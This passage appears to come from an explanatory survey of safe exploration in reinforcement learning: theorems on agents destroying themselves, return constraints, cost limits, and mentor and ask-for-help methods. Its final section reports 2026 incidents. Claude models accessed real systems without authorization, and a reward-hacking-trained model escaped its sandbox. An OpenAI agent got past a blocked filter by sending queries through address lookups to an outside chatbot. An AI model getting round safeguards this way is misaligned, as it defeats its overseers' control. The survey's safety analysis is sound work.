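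A machine with two actions shows how the proof works. "Work" gives a reward of 0.5. "Lever" gives 0 and destroys the agent with probability 1%. Suppose the agent survives 999 pulls of the lever and then never pulls it again. Another computable environment is identical up to this point, but there the 1,000th pull brings a reward of 1 forever. As in the work-or-dig example, the agent can't tell the two environments apart. In the second, it falls short of the optimal value by 0.5 at every step, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment must therefore make the 1,000th pull, and by the same argument every later one. Its chance of surviving 1,000 pulls is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%.

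Destruction may require several steps, such as walking to the lever, unlocking it and pulling it, so the proof uses induction on the length of the plan. If the agent carries out the first $m-1$ steps of a plan infinitely often, it keeps arriving at a point where one more step might lead to heaven, so it must take that step infinitely often too. Cohen and colleagues call this result the Try Everything Lemma. The theorem follows because each separate execution of a plan that is fatal with probability $p$ multiplies the chance of survival by at most $1-p$, and infinitely many executions reduce it to zero.

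Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, but only about situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time, because a weakly optimal agent can ignore an opportunity that becomes rarer and rarer.

Neither theorem covers optimality in mean, which Leike and colleagues proved for Thompson sampling. But Cohen and colleagues state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the Try Everything Lemma, even when the No Heaven Assumption fails.

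Researchers already knew that learners with sublinear regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps when traps exist. The new theorem is more surprising because asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent eventually do well from wherever it has ended up.

### How far the theorem reaches

The No Heaven Assumption is mild. It holds in an environment that gives a reward of 0.99 at every step, and in one that gives the maximum reward infinitely often but not for most of the agent's horizon. If the agent does receive nearly maximal rewards forever, it can safely stop exploring, because nothing it might find could be much better. Designers could arrange such rewards and build an agent that recognizes the arrangement, but Cohen and colleagues point out that this would amount to freezing the agent's policy.

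Restricting the class of environments is a more promising way to avoid this result, since the proof works only if the agent has to treat the imagined heaven as possible. In a finite MDP, the effect of a lever can't change after the 999th pull. But if transitions are random, this doesn't rule out heaven, because the lever might lead there with probability 1/1,000 and have failed so far by bad luck. The agent must then keep pulling, for the same reason that a learner with sublinear regret must keep checking the worse-looking of two arms. If the designer knows that every action always has the same result, one pull shows what the lever does, but that pull may be fatal. Cohen and colleagues chose the large class because they want results about advanced agents in the real world, which is not a fully observable finite MDP.

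The theorem does not limit how long the agent can survive. If the agent pulls the lever with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it has an 87% chance of surviving the first million steps and a 10% chance of surviving $10^{100}$. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still survive longer than any practical use requires. However, this example understates the risk because it has only one rarely pulled lever. The agent has to try every plan from every situation that keeps recurring, and many of those plans may be dangerous.

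"Incapacitated" also covers some harmless outcomes. A robot fenced off from a cliff counts as incapacitated because it can no longer fall, though its owner would call it protected. Cohen and colleagues concede that a chess program that cannot destroy itself is not incapacitated in any ordinary sense. But they argue that the ordinary abilities of a person or an autopilot include the means of destruction, so removing every such means would remove many other abilities too. Fences therefore suit a machine with a few known dangers better than an agent with many abilities.

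The definition also counts an event as inaccessible if its risk falls quickly enough. Suppose the $n$th pull of the lever is fatal with probability $1/(n+1)^2$. No fixed $p$ describes this risk, and the agent can pull the lever infinitely often and survive forever with probability 1/2.

An agent can also give up asymptotic optimality. The Bayes-optimal agent of the last section does so when it stops exploring because it expects another try to lose more reward than it gains. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, such an agent explores at first but stops for good after a failed try at step 100. Given the theorem, they call this reasonable. Stopping protects the agent only if its prior is suitable, because a Bayesian agent that mistakenly expects a high reward from a fatal action will take it.

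The methods below restrict exploration more deliberately.

### Staying where a return is possible

When a beginner flies a model helicopter, he keeps it low enough to land safely if he shuts it down. Moldovan and Abbeel turn this habit into a constraint. The agent has a home state and a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the possible MDPs. Someone may recall it at a random time $T$. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ:

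$$E_{\text{belief}}\big[\Pr(\text{return policy reaches home from } S_T)\big] \ge \delta$$

Here $S_T$ is the agent's state when the recall occurs. The agent follows the δ-safe policy with the highest expected total of reward and exploration bonus. The constraint works with any exploration method that uses bonuses, such as R-max.

Moldovan and Abbeel reject simpler definitions of safety. One is a list of safe states and actions, which fails because taking a slightly risky action once may be acceptable while repeating it forever is not. Another requires only that a way back exist in every possible MDP. Suppose the way home is through one of two corridors, the agent does not know which, and a wrong turn is final. A route home exists in either case, but the agent finds it only half the time.

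The third rejected definition averages the possible MDPs into one and requires the agent to be safe in that averaged MDP. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that a slope can always be climbed and a 0.2 probability that it never can. In the averaged MDP, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get up eventually. But the real agent has a 0.2 probability of being stuck forever.

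Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They keep the averaged MDP but subtract a penalty for each action whose effects are uncertain. For the slope, the penalty reduces the estimated chance of return from 1 to 0.6, below the true 0.8. The calculation counts the risk of getting stuck twice, so the agent is more cautious than δ-safety requires. The program first computes the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that satisfies the stricter condition, and repeats both steps after every move.

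A simulation tested the method on a rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars, using height data from a satellite. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the reduction in the entropy of its height map.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
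|---|---|---|
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint based on the averaged MDP did no better, even at 0.98. Caution improved exploration here, but the loosest of the three constraints gave the best result. A requirement of 1.0 would have kept the rover from exploring at all.

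The guarantee applies to each plan separately. The program treats the rover's current position as home each time it plans, so every new plan can carry its own 2% risk. If fifty plans each carried the full 2%, the chance that the rover could always get back would be $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. The guarantee also depends on the belief. The rover can judge a slope before driving onto it only because it can see the terrain at a distance. An agent that learned about each action only by taking it would have no evidence that an untried action was safe.

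An agent that can return to safety may still do damage on the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires each step to be safe and to leave the agent able to get back to states it knows are safe. In a test on a patch of Martian terrain, a rover that checked only the safety of the next step soon reached a place with no safe next move. A rover that checked only whether it could return attempted unsafe actions. The rover that checked both explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. The method predicts the safety of unvisited places from nearby ones, so it depends on the terrain varying smoothly.

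Both methods give up asymptotic optimality. If the agent can reach the highest reward only by taking an irreversible step, an agent that must always be able to return will never get that reward.

### Limiting expected harm

Instead of protecting the way home, a designer can put a price on each harm and limit the total. Each action has a cost $c$ as well as a reward, and the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

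A constrained MDP is a Markov decision process with limits on expected costs. Moldovan and Abbeel note that linear programming can solve it efficiently when the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are known. Their framework also supports such limits, for example a maximum probability of leaving a set of states that the designer has declared safe.

In the safe-or-edge example, suppose "off" has a cost of 1 and the expected cost per episode can be at most 0.01. With ε fixed at 0.1, an agent that prefers "edge" chooses "off" in 4.75% of episodes, which exceeds the limit. An agent that prefers "safe" chooses it in only 0.25%, which is within the limit.

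The limit applies to an average, so the agent can satisfy it and still have an accident. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent has a 92% chance of choosing "off" at least once. If a single "off" destroys the agent, the designer has to set the limit for the agent's whole life instead of one episode.

The agent may also exceed the limit while learning. Before it has tried either action in the second state, it has no reason to prefer "on", so if it breaks ties at random, it chooses "off" on half of first visits. The constraint affects its choices only after it has incurred the cost. The guarantee therefore holds for a policy based on accurate estimates, and the agent may have to do harm to get those estimates.

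Planning for the worst case within some margin of error doesn't solve this problem by itself. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, observe that such methods usually assume a model that is approximately right everywhere. To learn such a model by exploring, the agent would have to visit every failure state the method is supposed to avoid. They also argue that nobody can list all the bad outcomes in a complex environment in advance, so designers cannot assign a penalty to each.

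### Letting a mentor explore

A mentor, either a person or an existing program, can supply the missing knowledge without writing it down. The mentor chooses the action when the agent asks. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own.

Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. When it acts for itself, it takes the action that is best under its current beliefs. At each step, it hands control to the mentor with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain by watching. The formula for this probability is almost the same as Inq's. The main difference is that Mentee observes the mentor's actions instead of choosing informative actions itself.

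Both guarantees hold with probability 1 if the agent's horizon is bounded and its priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy:

- the probability of handing control to the mentor goes to zero;
- in the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's.

The first holds because there is only a finite amount of information to gain, which is also why Inq's exploration fades. The second follows because, once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it accurately predicts what the mentor's policy and its own would each earn, and it would switch if its own earned less.

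Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee outperformed this mentor and also Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. The test favours Mentee, since the other agents had no mentor, but it shows that a mentor who can only avoid traps can be enough for an agent to learn to do better.

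A supervisor who vetoes dangerous actions would interfere less, and Cohen and colleagues would prefer to use one if that person could be trusted to recognize every danger. They doubt that anyone could, because a person may avoid a complicated, fatal sequence of actions by never thinking of it, and still fail to recognize the danger when an agent begins one.

Mentee explores safely, but no safety guarantee covers its own actions. While exploiting, it may misjudge an unfamiliar action and destroy itself. Cohen and Hutter's later agent addresses this by assuming the worst.

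The pessimistic agent ranks possible environments by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a chosen share β. It then follows the policy whose lowest value across these environments is highest:

$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of environments the agent has kept. The optimistic agent of Sunehag and Hutter, which inspired the design, uses a maximum instead of the minimum.

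Suppose "work" always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent believes an untried lever has a 96% chance of giving 1 forever and a 4% chance of giving 0 forever. An agent that maximizes expected reward pulls the lever, because 0.96 is more than 0.5. So does a pessimistic agent with β = 0.95, because the first possibility alone has a probability above β. With β = 0.97, the agent must consider both possibilities. In the worst case the lever gives 0, so the agent keeps working.

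Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it draws one environment and one mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates the policy's value in that environment. It asks the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the worst-case value is 0.5, the mentor policy's value is 0.9 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it asks with probability 0.2. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero.

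As with Mentee, the agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and requests for help become rare. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety theorem about events in a given complexity class, which limits how hard an event may be to compute. For any such event, with a suitable set of environments and a high enough β, the agent will, with probability as close to 1 as desired, never be the first to make it happen. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it.

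The theorem covers only events without precedent, so it no longer protects against an accident once the mentor has caused it. The agent is also computationally impractical, and Cohen and Hutter can only hope that approximations will keep its properties. They cite an older experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Delegating and asking for help

Matching a mentor's performance is a modest goal if the mentor is mediocre. A regret bound is a stronger goal because it limits how much reward the agent loses compared with the best policy from the start. Regret includes the reward lost after the agent enters a trap, whereas asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with the best policy still available there. If an agent must choose between two unmarked doors and one leads to a trap, it cannot guarantee low regret on its own, but it can if it is told which door is safe.

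Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a regret bound for an agent that lives only once in an environment that may contain traps. The agent uses a form of posterior sampling, with an added routine that decides which actions to leave to an adviser. Cohen, Catt and Hutter explain that the agent takes an action in a state only after it has seen the adviser take it there, and that the adviser must always have some chance of choosing the best action. The adviser can often choose worse actions, but it must avoid traps while demonstrating. If it takes the best action in some state a tenth of the time, an agent that learns only by watching has to delegate in that state about ten times, on average, before it sees that action.

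Kosoy's analysis is limited to MDPs with finitely many states and actions and a finite list of hypotheses about which MDP is the true one. The designer also has to tune the algorithm for a particular discount rate in advance, so it doesn't keep improving indefinitely with fixed settings. A rule that relies on having seen the adviser in the same state is useless where states never recur.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Small risks accumulate in this product. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% in each round has an average payoff of 0.999, but its chance of lasting 1,000 rounds is about 37%, and its chance of lasting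 10,000 is about 0.005%. To survive with high probability, the agent has to keep the sum of its risks small, which is a stronger requirement than the average risk going to zero.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, any algorithm either constantly asks the mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They then assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the standard model of online learning, where mistakes do no lasting damage. Under this assumption, the agent's regret and its rate of asking both go to zero as the number of rounds grows. They conclude that an agent that can ask for help can learn any such class even when catastrophe is possible.

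This result concerns the chance of catastrophe, not reward in general. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to MDPs with irreversible transitions and infinitely many states. Under standard online-learning assumptions, both regret and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of time steps. If requests grew as the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million.

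The agent can manage this in an infinite state space because it transfers knowledge between similar states. A rover that has watched its mentor refuse a slope of 30 degrees doesn't need to ask about one of 31. It needs help where nothing it has learned is close enough to apply. The method therefore depends heavily on how similarity is defined, because if two situations look alike to the agent but one is fatal, it may not ask when it should. Plaut and colleagues suggest that theirs may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets.

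### What each method gives up

| Method | Knowledge from outside | What it guarantees | Asymptotic optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a way home | a reliable belief about untried actions | a minimum chance of return for each plan | given up |
| Limit on expected harm | a cost for each harm | low average harm once estimates are accurate | given up where the limit excludes the best policy |
| Mentee | a safe mentor | at least the mentor's value in the limit | given up |
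| Pessimism with a mentor | a safe mentor | the same, and probably no unprecedented event | given up |
| Delegation | an adviser who sometimes takes the best action, and a finite list of hypotheses | low regret despite traps | replaced by low regret, at the cost of advice |
| Asking for help | a mentor, and similarity between states | sublinear regret and few requests | replaced by low regret, at the cost of advice |

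The last two methods don't contradict the theorem about agents being destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment and learns about an action only by taking it. An adviser who never pulls a lever provides evidence about the lever that the agent could otherwise get only by risking its existence. If the adviser is known to try the best action from time to time, the adviser's refusal to pull the lever is also evidence against the 1,000th pull leading to heaven.

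Cohen, Catt and Hutter leave open whether there is a guarantee for general environments that is stronger than matching a mentor but does not doom the agent.

### The training pauses of 2026

Two AI companies interrupted reinforcement learning in the summer and autumn of 2026 after their models had acted outside permitted limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor that detects attempts to probe or escape the environment. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained closed until someone could review them.

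Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security. It also faults the models for motivated reasoning, since they may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and for recklessness in pursuing a narrow goal. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed, particularly those in which a model could earn reward by cheating or could succeed only by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked other systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave as much. Anthropic later added that its audits before release had given no sign of misalignment this severe.

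Anthropic's explanation concerns the reward, and the company doesn't name exploration as a cause. In reinforcement learning with sampled answers, sampling produces the first instance of an unusual behaviour, and the reward determines whether it becomes common.

OpenAI's case began on September 20, in a training run where an agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web without access to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) recounts the events from OpenAI's own report. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the agent tried other search engines, looked for the answer in a benchmark's data, and then tried to contact a public chatbot. A filter blocked that request. The agent then discovered that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send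 questions to a chatbot. An employee stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, as well as their evaluation and any use involving tools. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was the company's second such pause. OpenAI blamed a gap in its network controls and classed the agent's behaviour as misalignment. It did not attribute the behaviour to exploration either, and the sequence looks more like a determined search for an answer than random trials.

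OpenAI said that its reward signal already penalized what the agent did. Such a penalty can make the behaviour rarer in later runs, but the agent has to do it at least once before the penalty has any effect, which is similar to the trouble with SARSA.

OpenAI responded by tightening the containment of its agents. It first set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then fixed these problems. Training resumed on October 1 with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
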